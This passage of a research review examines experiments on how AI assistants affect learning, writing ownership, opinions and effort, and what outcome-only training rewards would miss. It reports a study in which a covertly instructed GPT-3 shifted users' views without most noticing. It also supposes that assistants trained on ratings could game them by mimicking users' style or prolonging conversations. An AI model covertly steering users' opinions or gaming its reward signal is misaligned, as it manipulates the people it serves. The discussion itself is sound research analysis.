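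| 2 | Fractions | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the skip rate in Experiment 2, where $p = 0.24$.

Experiment 1 has the largest gap in solve rates and the weakest design. To screen for basic fraction skills, the experimenters excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. It probably removed many of the weakest control participants while keeping equally weak ones in the AI group. In the worst case, where everyone excluded would have failed all three test problems, including them would bring both groups' solve rates to about 0.55 and erase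 the gap.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed Experiment 2 to fix it. Participants first tried three easy problems without help, and those who solved none were excluded, this time about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost the assistant. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. This effect is small, but it is a better estimate for fractions than the one from the first experiment. Experiment 3 used a similar design with reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and found a gap of 13 points among 168 people.

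In all three experiments, the gap in skip rates is about half the size of the gap in solve rates. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so perhaps half of the shortfall comes from people who didn't try, though some of them would have got the problem wrong anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant that finishes a problem in seconds changes how long people think a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Annoyance is another possible explanation, since losing a source of instant answers is a bigger loss than losing a sidebar of old solutions.

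Participants also had little reason to care about fractions. They received a few dollars however well they did, and many probably expected never to need the skill again. In the terms of the ten-turn example, their $w$ may have been close to zero, and getting the answer from GPT-5 was a sensible way to spend the time. The high-school students in Turkey had more at stake.

After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. Because people chose how to use the assistant, these differences don't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is harmless. The groups had similar scores on three easy problems at the start, which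 is some evidence that they were comparable, but so few easy problems are a weak measure of ability or motivation.

The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the assistant at all, and the chat logs mostly confirm it. Their experience was therefore much the same as the control group's, but they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with the control group's 77%. There were only 37 of them, but the most likely reason for the difference is that people who ignore an available source of answers are better at fractions, or more interested in them. The same kind of selection could account for some of the difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

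### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's experiment is closer to the work people do with assistants. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write both programs in full if asked. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

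The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. This fits what happened during the tasks, where the median programmer in the control group had to fix three errors and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people material that was later on the quiz. None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so the gap shows that the AI group learned less, not that they lost knowledge they already had.

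The AI group saved surprisingly little time. According to Anthropic's summary, the tasks took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second program, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time. A reward for working code would have reflected that small advantage but not the difference in quiz scores.

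Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people spent their time. Some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. Four people had the assistant write everything and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They understood more, scoring 65%, and took 22 minutes, less than three minutes longer than the fastest group. Another four repeatedly asked the assistant to find and fix their errors. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24%.

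Two people had the assistant write the code, as the fastest group did, but then asked questions until they understood it. They scored 86%. Their conversations would have looked like pure delegation for most of the session, and only a few questions, asked after the code was written, set them apart. An outcome-only reward gives no credit for answering those questions well, because the product is finished by then.

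These groups are tiny, and here too people chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked conceptual questions may be the kind who learn quickly anyway. Everyone also received a flat fee of $150 and instructions to work as fast as possible, which gave them little incentive to be curious. Several people in the AI group said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked, and some described themselves as lazy. This suggests that at least some of them valued understanding more after the quiz than they had during the task.

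### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Other experiments found that people learned more with AI, or at least as much. In an undergraduate physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students learned more with the tutor, in less time, and reported more engagement and motivation. The control group had a teacher and a well-regarded teaching method, so the AI tutor was compared with something stronger than a textbook and notes.

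The education company Eedi and Google's LearnLM team tested an AI tutor on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. For seven weeks, pupils who needed help with mathematics chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The Stanford review reports that pupils in the LearnLM group did at least as well as those with human tutors, and did better when they moved on to new topics. Success on a new topic is good evidence of understanding, because a pupil can't succeed just by remembering the last answer. But an expert human tutor reviewed every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it, so the trial doesn't show how well pupils would learn from an unsupervised chatbot at home.

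Tutor CoPilot goes further in this direction, since the student never talks to the AI, which instead suggests replies to a human tutor. It was tested in online mathematics sessions over two months, with 900 tutors and 1,800 students from American schools in low-income areas. According to *LLM Support for Tutors*, 66% of the students whose tutors had the tool passed the test for their lesson, compared with 62% of the others. Among students of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was nine percentage points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. End-of-year exam results did not differ significantly between the two groups. Perhaps two months was too short to affect an exam covering the whole year, or perhaps students had forgotten some of what they learned by then.

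The Stanford review also includes a trial in Sierra Leone with substantial human involvement. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini, in a mode designed to guide students, for half of their mathematics lessons. The 1,423 students worked in pairs towards goals their teachers had set, and discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to take an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of pair work and discussion. In *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, Langreo (2026) reports on a separate Stanford brief and names the human tutor's level of involvement as a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works.

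Yet AI can also help without a teacher in the conversation. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. The students worked under supervision and took tests without AI immediately afterwards and a week later. Those who had used AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, and the advantage was still there after a week. This was partly because AI saved them time on writing, which they used to look for information.

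This result is the opposite of the tradeoff in the ten-turn example, because help with the product gave students more time to learn. But the benefit varied with how students used the tools, according to a further analysis by Contractor and Reyes described in the Stanford review. Students who mostly had AI draft the essay wrote better essays while they had it, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote another essay alone. The gains lasted better among students who used AI mainly for explanations. Like the split in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, this comparison is between people who chose their own approach.

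There is also some evidence from workplaces. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied call-centre workers who had an AI assistant while they dealt with customers. Shen and Tamkin report that the assistant raised the number of issues workers resolved by 15% on average. Like a practice score, that figure measures performance with the assistant available. But the software sometimes went down, which created an unplanned test without it, and workers who had been using it kept some of their gains. Customers' problems recur, so a worker who has seen a good reply once may well be able to reuse it, while a student who copies the answer to one equation can't use it on the next.

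### Is giving the answer the problem?

In another trial covered by the Stanford review, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on a series of tasks. Half got the correct answer and an explanation immediately. The other half got encouragement and hints first, and the answer only later. The students who got the answer immediately did better on the final test. The results from the Turkish school and the self-reported hint users in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggest the reverse, that an assistant should give hints and withhold answers to help people learn. Cao and colleagues tested something close to that rule, though their hint group did eventually get the answers.

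The Stanford review suggests that the quality of the guidance may explain the contradiction. Teachers wrote the material behind the guided tutor in Turkey, while GPT-5 generated its own hints in Cao and colleagues' trial and eventually revealed the answer anyway. It could also matter whether people get the answer as feedback on their work or before they start, as the open chatbot in Turkey allowed. If so, the harm would come from skipping the attempt, and an assistant could safely explain everything once the person had tried. But two other trials in the review, both with students in the United States, tested related ideas about timing and found no significant benefit. In one, students didn't learn significantly more when they had to attempt the task before getting help from AI.

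Cao and colleagues' students also felt more independent when they got hints first, even though they learned less. Agency and understanding are both process values, but this result suggests that an assistant that supports one may not support the other, although feeling independent isn't the same as having agency. A developer who rewarded an assistant for making users feel independent might well get one that gives hints first.

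Hints and explanations also take time away from practice, which is itself a way to learn. In the largest of the tutoring trials, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave some of 6,997 American students, aged roughly 11 to 14, an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations while they practised mathematics on a computer. Students with the tutor worked more slowly, answered fewer questions, and did no better overall on a later test. The tutor improved results on one practised item, but only among students who had to get three questions right in a row before moving on.

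### Short trials and untested rewards

The Stanford review is the broadest survey of this research. At the end of June 2026, its collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education, and the reviewers judged 52 of them strong enough to establish cause and effect. They used a language model for part of the screening, so they may have missed some. They mainly conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, and that neither use helps consistently. In the *Education Week* article *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reports that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

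The review found no evidence either way on whether gains last. Several trials tested people again after three days to a week. Barcaui (2025) gave 85 Brazilian business students a surprise test 45 days after they had prepared a presentation. Those who had used ChatGPT scored lower than those who had used ordinary study materials. But they had also spent less time preparing (3.2 hours compared with 5.8), so the lower scores may reflect shorter study as much as any other effect of using ChatGPT. Some students would gladly accept a lower score on a later test in return for fewer hours of work. An outcome-only reward can't identify those students, because it scores the presentation and ignores both the preparation time and the later test.

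Researchers studying effects over years have to do without random assignment. One such observational study looked at endoscopists' skills. Another, by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), used 3.2 million interactions with an American mathematics platform. Some of the platform's problems are text that a student can paste into a chatbot, while others involve graphs that are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about a quarter relative to the graph problems. That drop would take a student from 80% correct to about 75%. Something else might have changed how students did on text problems in the same period, but the pattern matches what Bastani and colleagues found in a single term.

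None of these trials compares assistants trained with different rewards. The two tutors in the Turkish school were the same model with different instructions, so whatever rewards OpenAI used to train GPT-4 were the same for both. Encouragingly, this means a developer can prevent some of the harm without retraining the model, but it also means the 17% loss doesn't measure the effect of outcome-only training. Liu and colleagues blame developers for optimising assistants for short-term helpfulness. That may be right, but their experiments only compare people who had GPT-5 with people who didn't, so the results can't show which part of its training, if any, made it so ready to hand over answers.

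The closest trial in the Stanford review is by Rotter and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning to decide when 105 university students in Spain could open a chatbot during a reading task. These students did better on the final test than students with unlimited access, and no better than students with no chatbot. But the training did not change what the chatbot wrote. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on practice scores alone and the other on practice scores plus an unaided test. New students would then work with one copy or the other for a term and sit an exam without it some weeks later.

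## Experiments on control and authorship in writing and design

To study agency and authorship, experimenters have to record how people made the work or ask them how they feel about it. An exam some weeks later would show what people learned, but not whether the work they handed in was their own.

### How to measure ownership and control

Researchers usually measure psychological ownership with a short questionnaire. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how much ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection they felt toward what they had written, then averaged the four ratings into an ownership score. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, used sliders running from "me" to "AI" to ask who the text should belong to, who controlled its content, and who took the lead in writing it.

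Computer logs provide a record that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Lee, Liang and Yang (2022), in *CoAuthor*, built a text editor in which writers could press a key to get five possible continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The editor recorded every insertion, deletion and accepted suggestion, which makes it possible to work out how much of the final text the writer typed. Across 1,445 stories and essays by 63 people, the average was 73%. Another measure, *equality*, compares how often each side added text:

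$$\text{equality} = 1 - \left|\frac{H - M}{H + M}\right|$$

Here $H$ is the number of passages the writer typed and $M$ is the number of suggestions the writer accepted. A writer who types 30 passages and accepts 10 suggestions scores 0.5. The score is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when the whole text comes from either the writer or the model.

Neither figure is a good measure of who made the decisions. In one story, GPT-3 suggested a sentence that introduced a Dr. John, and the writer built the next part of the plot around him. The writer's later sentences about Dr. John all count as the writer's own. About 13% of the accepted suggestions in the stories introduced a new name, and writers later reused a fifth of those names. Logs can also show who started each exchange, but in this editor it was always the writer, because suggestions came only on request.

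Experimenters can also ask people to publish the text and see whose name they put on it. This measures their willingness to sign the text, which may be only weakly related to the other measures.

Writers' questionnaire answers are only loosely related to the logs of what they typed. In *CoAuthor*, people who typed a larger share of the text tended to feel more ownership, but the correlation was only 0.3, so differences in share accounted for about 9% of the variation in ownership. The correlation between the number of edits and ownership was just 0.1. Satisfaction was almost unrelated to the share typed (0.1 for stories and 0.0 for essays), so it is a poor substitute for measuring authorship.

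### Output quality and users' preferences

In 2022, most tests of language models ignored users. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, published that year, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a framework called HALIE to include them. It classifies measurements by whether they concern the output or the process, whether they come from the user or an outsider, and whether they assess quality or preference. This gives eight combinations, and a standard benchmark covers only one, an outsider's assessment of the output's quality.

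Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 records of people using four models for conversation, quiz questions, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. In the summary task, people corrected a draft that a model had written. Outside judges found 89% of the drafts from TextBabbage, a small version of GPT-3, consistent with the original article, compared with 65% from the much larger TextDavinci. But users had to edit TextBabbage's drafts the most and rated their helpfulness 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for TextDavinci's.

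The outside judges and the users clearly disagreed, but the judges rated the model's first draft, while an outcome-only reward would score the summary after the user had corrected it. The result is therefore better evidence against rewarding single replies than against outcome-only rewards.

The crosswords are a closer match, because the final product is the completed grid. Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one, and on another they did worse with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that people mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help. An outcome score would have been more reliable than the users' opinions, at least for anyone who wanted a correct grid. Some players wanted other things too, and one said the task might be less fun if the AI supplied all the answers.

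The result was different again in conversation, where users rated TextDavinci above an older model, Davinci, on most measures but were equally willing to keep talking to either, possibly because Davinci's replies were more specific to what the user had just said. Averaging all the ratings would have hidden this. However, Lee and colleagues describe such reversals as a minority of the results in the quiz task, where the best model overall was also the one users found easiest and most helpful.

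### Signing a text without feeling that you own it

Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people to produce four postcards about an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a blog. People wrote one postcard themselves. For the other three, they changed up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose one of three AI drafts, and received an AI draft without a choice. They mostly felt that these three postcards belonged to the AI, but when they filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on each one. The researchers call this the *AI ghostwriter effect*, in which people don't feel that they own a text but still present themselves as its author.

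The size of the effect depends heavily on the form people fill in. In a second study, 96 people received finished postcards and chose the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 named the AI. Some people in the first study may have treated the author box as a place to enter their own name. Those in the second study who felt less ownership were somewhat more likely to credit the AI, but the correlation was only 0.24, so a byline is weak evidence of how someone feels about a text.

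The second study also compared an AI ghostwriter with a supposed human one. Each participant received two postcards, one labeled as written by an AI and the other as written by a person called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both, and participants had no influence over either text. They still felt more ownership of the postcard labeled "AI", by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and this difference came from the label alone.

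They also credited Sasha a little more often than the AI, 79 times compared with 71. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but the statistic they give is larger than the test they name can produce from a gap of eight people.

People's sense of control also did not always match the decisions they had made. In the first study, participants felt no more in control when they chose one of three drafts, a small but real decision, than when they received a single draft. Being able to change 30 words made them feel more in control but did not significantly increase their sense of ownership, although with 30 participants the study could easily have missed a modest increase.

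### An assistant with an opinion

A writer can type most of a text and still have little control over what it argues. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 US adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to support one side.

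People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side their assistant supported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistant that criticised social media shifted answers by a similar amount in the opposite direction.

The share of text that came from the assistant would have given little warning of this. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from suggestions. Most people also failed to notice the bias. Even among those whose opinions conflicted with the assistant's suggestions, only 30% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

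Haste played a part. The assistant had the largest effect on the posts of people who spent less than 160 seconds writing, perhaps because people who were paid by the task accepted whatever let them finish quickly. But it also had a clear effect on the posts of people who spent four to six minutes, and haste doesn't explain why the survey answers changed. Jakesch and colleagues couldn't determine how the assistant persuaded people. People may have come to believe an argument because they had just written it.

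An outcome-only reward for a well-written post would score good posts on either side equally, so it wouldn't discourage an assistant from choosing the user's side for them. It wouldn't encourage this either, since the bias in this experiment came from deliberate instructions. Participants took the survey within minutes of writing, so the experiment doesn't show how long their new opinions lasted. While they last, these opinions affect even someone who had no interest in writing the post themselves, because that person has changed their mind without noticing why.

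### Which designs restore ownership?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different design could make writers feel more ownership of AI-assisted text. In autumn 2025 they recruited 176 adults with university degrees in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each person wrote three texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a project proposal with AI, and a cover letter with AI. The GPT-4o assistant offered one sentence at a time, only on request, and showed it in grey until the writer accepted it.

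For the proposal, the button said "Ask AI". For the cover letter it said "Ask Emma", and the editor presented Emma as a coach who helped with style and tone. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had also uploaded a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o listed five features of the sample's style, and the assistant then tried to match them. The average ownership scores, as estimated by the study's statistical model, were:

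| | Email, no AI | Proposal, "Ask AI" | Cover letter, "Ask Emma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writing sample | 5.58 | 4.43 | 4.35 |
| Writing sample | 5.68 | 4.77 | 5.21 |

Without a writing sample, people rated their ownership of the AI-assisted texts more than a point lower than their ownership of the email. The coach made no apparent difference. With a sample, ownership of the cover letter was 0.86 points higher, and the remaining gap between the letter and the email was not statistically significant. Ownership of the proposal was only 0.34 points higher, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report an overall benefit of 0.43 points from a writing sample, but that figure includes the email, which involved no AI that could match the writer's style. The average benefit for the two assisted texts is 0.60 points.

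Matching the writer's style is therefore the only feature the experiment shows to have helped, and it helped mainly in combination with the coach. Zhang and colleagues also recommend waiting for the writer to ask, keeping suggestions short, and making them visibly different from the writer's own words. These may well be good ideas, but every assisted task had all three, so the results can't show whether they made a difference. The comparison with the email is also weaker than it looks, because people might feel more attached to an email than to a proposal even if they wrote both alone. The comparison between people with and without a writing sample avoids this problem because both groups wrote the same kinds of text.

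Zhang and colleagues think the sample helped because suggestions in a writer's own voice feel less like someone else's words. But uploading a sample may itself make people feel that they have contributed something, whatever the assistant does with it. In their first postcard study, Draxler and colleagues had everyone supply writing samples and told everyone that the AI was personalised, though this was true for only half of them. The two halves felt equal ownership, which favours the second explanation. The evidence is far from conclusive, because each half had only 15 people and GPT-4o is probably much better at imitating style than the model used in that study. To test the two explanations, someone could repeat the newer experiment with samples from everyone and have the assistant ignore half of them.

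### Feeling like the author and being the author

People also accepted more suggestions when the assistant had a sample of their writing to match. Accepted suggestions made up roughly 30% of the final text in the assisted tasks. Zhang and colleagues put the increase from style matching at five percentage points, but this average again includes the email, so the increase in the two assisted texts must have been about seven. People whose assistant imitated their style therefore wrote less of the text themselves but felt more ownership of it.

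They had no more control than everyone else, with the same buttons and the same single sentence to accept or ignore. An assistant trained on answers to the ownership questionnaire could therefore raise its score just by learning to sound like the user.

The share of words isn't a perfect measure of authorship either. Someone who accepts a sentence because it says what they were about to write has arguably given up very little, and style matching may produce more sentences like that. Zhang and colleagues' software also misses ideas that a writer takes from a suggestion and rewords. Still, the feeling of authorship and the share of words moved in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to use one as a stand-in for the other.

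Other designs might raise both. Zhang and colleagues cite Joshi and Vogel (2025), who found that making people write longer prompts partly restored their sense of ownership. Someone who writes a longer prompt usually supplies more of the content, so the feeling would have some basis in what they did. Clarifying questions could work similarly, by letting the user make decisions that the assistant would otherwise make alone.

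### A score at every step of a design

One alternative to rewarding only the final product is to give feedback throughout the work. Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* by asking 353 people to design chairs on a screen, using menus and sliders for the arms, legs, dimensions, colours and material. Each person had one of three goals: to make cheerful, dependable or unique chairs. Participants worked for five minutes without feedback, then for five more with a score from 0 to 100 that changed after every adjustment.

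For half of the participants, the score reflected the goal. Nath and colleagues had collected chairs from 120 earlier participants and modelled how common each feature was for each goal, so a chair scored highly if it had the features those participants tended to choose for that goal. The other half received an equally consistent score based on arbitrary preferences unrelated to the goal.

Once there was a score, people made about 25 more adjustments and spent about 1.6 seconds less on each. Everyone did the scored round last, so some of this may be due to practice. Each person's chairs also became slightly more alike, though they remained varied. When Nath and colleagues rescored the chairs made with the arbitrary score by the relevant measure, they found that the chairs had kept getting closer to the goal, so people had not simply pursued the arbitrary score.

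Participants disagreed about whether the score improved the experience. Some wrote that it helped them learn what the controls did and gave them confidence. Others found it distracting, or said it made them anxious or reduced their sense of agency. Some ignored it. People found the relevant score more useful than the arbitrary one for the cheerful and dependable chairs, but saw no significant difference for the unique chairs. This makes sense because the score rewarded people for making what others had already made.

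These participants could ignore a bad score, whereas an AI model in training can't, so the study doesn't predict what such a reward would do to an assistant. It is still a useful example of how scoring every step differs from scoring the process. Each score rated the chair as it stood, much as Zhou and colleagues' critic rated each turn by its contribution to the code. An anxious participant and one who was enjoying the task would have got the same score for the same chair.

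### When the user only wants the text

None of these experiments asked people beforehand whether they wanted to do the writing themselves, so a lower ownership score doesn't show that they lost anything they valued. The score may just accurately reflect how much they contributed. If the assistant supplied 30% of a cover letter, the applicant has good reason to feel less like its author.

Zhang and colleagues' participants had little reason to mind the assistant's involvement. They were writing for imaginary companies and applying for an imaginary job, and they received $8 plus a bonus of $5 or $10 if their texts were good enough. On a scale of 1 to 7, they reported about 0.9 points less mental workload with the assistant. Their average satisfaction was about 4.8 for the email, 5.4 for the proposal and 5.6 for the cover letter. Raters scored the proposals 0.28 points lower than the emails,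 but there was no significant difference for the letters. The assistant therefore seems useful to someone who just wants a decent letter with less effort.

The case is different if the person has to answer for the text. One of the four ownership questions is about responsibility, and someone who feels less responsible for an email may check it less carefully. That could cause problems for the recipient even if the sender is satisfied. This is only a possibility, because the experiment measured how people felt and didn't track what they did with the texts.

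Readers may also care who wrote a text even when the person who signs it doesn't care. Draxler and colleagues asked the 30 people in their first study whether labelling AI-assisted text should be mandatory. Thirteen said yes, some because people ought to know whether they are dealing with a human or an algorithm. Seventeen said no, and several compared the AI to an ordinary tool. One worried that friends would be offended to learn that the participant "couldn't be bothered" to write, and so clearly expected them to value the effort as well as the text.

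*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* advises managers that a passive role in early creative work can reduce both workers' satisfaction and the quality of what they produce, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being excluded. Where exclusion lowers quality, even an outcome-only reward gives an assistant some reason to involve the writer.

A person who is happy to hand over today's text might also find the next one less interesting to write, though the evidence for this is thinner. *From humans to AI* cites a warning that long reliance on AI may weaken people's curiosity and sense of challenge. It also cites a study in which people who worked with AI showed no significant gain in creative motivation or confidence, while people who worked with another person did. That result doesn't show that working with AI reduced motivation, and the comparison with human partners doesn't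 show how people would have done alone. A lasting loss would matter most to someone like the grant applicant, who wants only the text this week but will have to write the next one without help.

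## Records of time and effort, and benchmarks that score the collaboration

Effort is easier to recover from a transcript than authorship is, because the transcript contains everything the user typed and everything the assistant gave them to read. Imai and colleagues use this to score whole sessions. They count tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and define a session's cost as

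$$C = \text{user tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{agent tokens}$$

The assistant's tokens count for half because people read faster than they write. A session's productivity is then

$$P = z(Q) - z(C)$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the final product and $z$ converts each figure into standard deviations above or below the average for that task. This is close to the PARADISE formula, except that the researchers chose the weights themselves.

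Suppose grant applications written with an assistant have an average cost of 6,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and both of the researcher's possible applications are one standard deviation better than average. In the drafting conversation, the researcher writes 500 tokens and receives three long drafts totalling 15,000. The cost is 8,000, so the productivity is $1 - 1 = 0$. In the questioning conversation, the researcher writes 1,000 tokens and receives 6,000. The cost is 4,000, so the productivity is $1 + 1 = 2$. The questioning conversation scores higher even though the researcher wrote twice as much.

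### Equally good plans at seventy times the cost

Imai and colleagues applied the index to 184 sessions in which people worked with an agent on a travel plan, a table of data or a summary of earlier research. They added 42 sessions of their own, in which people used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a dataset and chart the result. A language model graded the products against a rubric, and its grades correlated reasonably well with human graders' (0.68 and 0.74). Among the completed travel plans with top grades, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324.

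This range doesn't show that the high-effort sessions wasted anyone's time. Some of these travellers may have enjoyed comparing itineraries, and the index doesn't separate them from travellers who had to keep correcting the agent.

An obvious remedy is to subtract a little from the reward for every token, but the results tell against doing so at the same rate for every task. In the research summaries, sessions that cost more tended to produce better work, with a correlation of +0.55. The correlation was +0.27 for travel plans and −0.13 for data tables. For the charts it was −0.48, so the longer sessions tended to end in worse charts. A uniform penalty would press hardest on the long research sessions, which on average produced the best summaries. (The extra conversation may not have been what improved them. People who cared more about their summary may have talked for longer and also insisted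 on better work.)

The index compares each session only with others on the same task, so it doesn't mark down research summaries for taking longer than charts. But it still applies a uniform penalty, because within every task one standard deviation of extra time or effort cancels one standard deviation of extra quality. A summary that is well above average because the user spent far longer on it can get the same score as an average one. Imai and colleagues report that their main findings hold under other weights, but a developer who wanted to train on the index would still have to choose the weights.

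Imai and colleagues also compared the most productive quarter of sessions with the least productive quarter. In the most productive sessions, the agent asked questions that clarified or redirected the task (*probing*) in 44% of its turns, compared with 27% in the least productive. Users in the least productive sessions also had to repair misunderstandings more often, 0.83 times per session compared with 0.22. They conclude that good agents ask early, which saves the user from correcting them later.

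That may be right, but the agents probed equally often in both groups, 1.81 times per session on average. The percentages differ because the productive sessions had fewer turns, partly because low cost is one of the two criteria for counting a session as productive. Easy requests could produce the same pattern, since the agent might ask a question or two, give a good answer and have nothing left to repair. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the study is correlational and call for experiments in which agents are made to ask early. Until someone runs them, the 44% is enough reason to test early questions but only weak evidence for rewarding them.

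### Users' ratings mostly ignore the cost

If users' ratings reflected the effort a session took, a developer could skip the token counting and train on the ratings. Imai and colleagues checked whether, among sessions of similar quality, users gave lower ratings to those that took more effort. Of six ratings, only overall satisfaction in the first set of sessions reliably fell as effort rose, and the correlation was modest (−0.24). Ratings of outcome quality, communication, effectiveness and even speed had no clear relationship with effort.

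By contrast, users' confidence in their charts rose with the effort they spent (+0.41). This could be reasonable, since someone who has spent an hour questioning a chart has more grounds to trust it than someone who accepted the first version. But an assistant trained to make users confident might learn to prolong the conversation.

The ratings also barely correlated with the graded quality of the products (between −0.09 and +0.14). Perhaps users and the grader judged travel plans by different criteria. Two developers could test the same assistant and reach opposite conclusions about long conversations because one asked about satisfaction and the other about confidence.

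### A timed trial, and what happened to it

People can also believe that a tool saved them time when it slowed them down. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

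Unlike the token counts, this is causal evidence, because AI was assigned to tasks at random, but the technology has improved enormously since. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), with both intervals including zero.

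METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users were less likely to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more developers. Those who did take part chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

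Surveys give much higher numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, like an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build and isn't very important. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group, and may have been either better calibrated or overcorrecting.

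The most recent trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is a pilot study that compares two models. Participants had eight hours of their own active time to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large gain from one model to the next, but no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much time either model saves over working unaided.

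So the 19% slowdown no longer describes AI's effect on programmers, and METR's trials haven't produced a reliable figure to replace it. METR's finding that developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points is more relevant to rewards. METR knew of no other study that had compared surveyed and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. The finding comes from only sixteen developers, but together with the ratings in Imai and colleagues' sessions, it is a good reason to measure time directly instead of relying on users' reports.

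### Benchmarks that put a user into the task

A standard benchmark gives an agent complete instructions and checks the result. Several newer benchmarks add a person, or a program that simulates one, and score some of what happens before the result.

Most of Imai and colleagues' sessions came from *Collaborative Gym*, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A person and an agent share a workspace where either can act without waiting for the other, for instance by searching a database or editing a document. Besides the quality of the product, the environment measures how evenly the participants share the initiative. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, give the formula as

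$$H = \frac{-\sum_{u} p_u \log p_u}{\log n}$$

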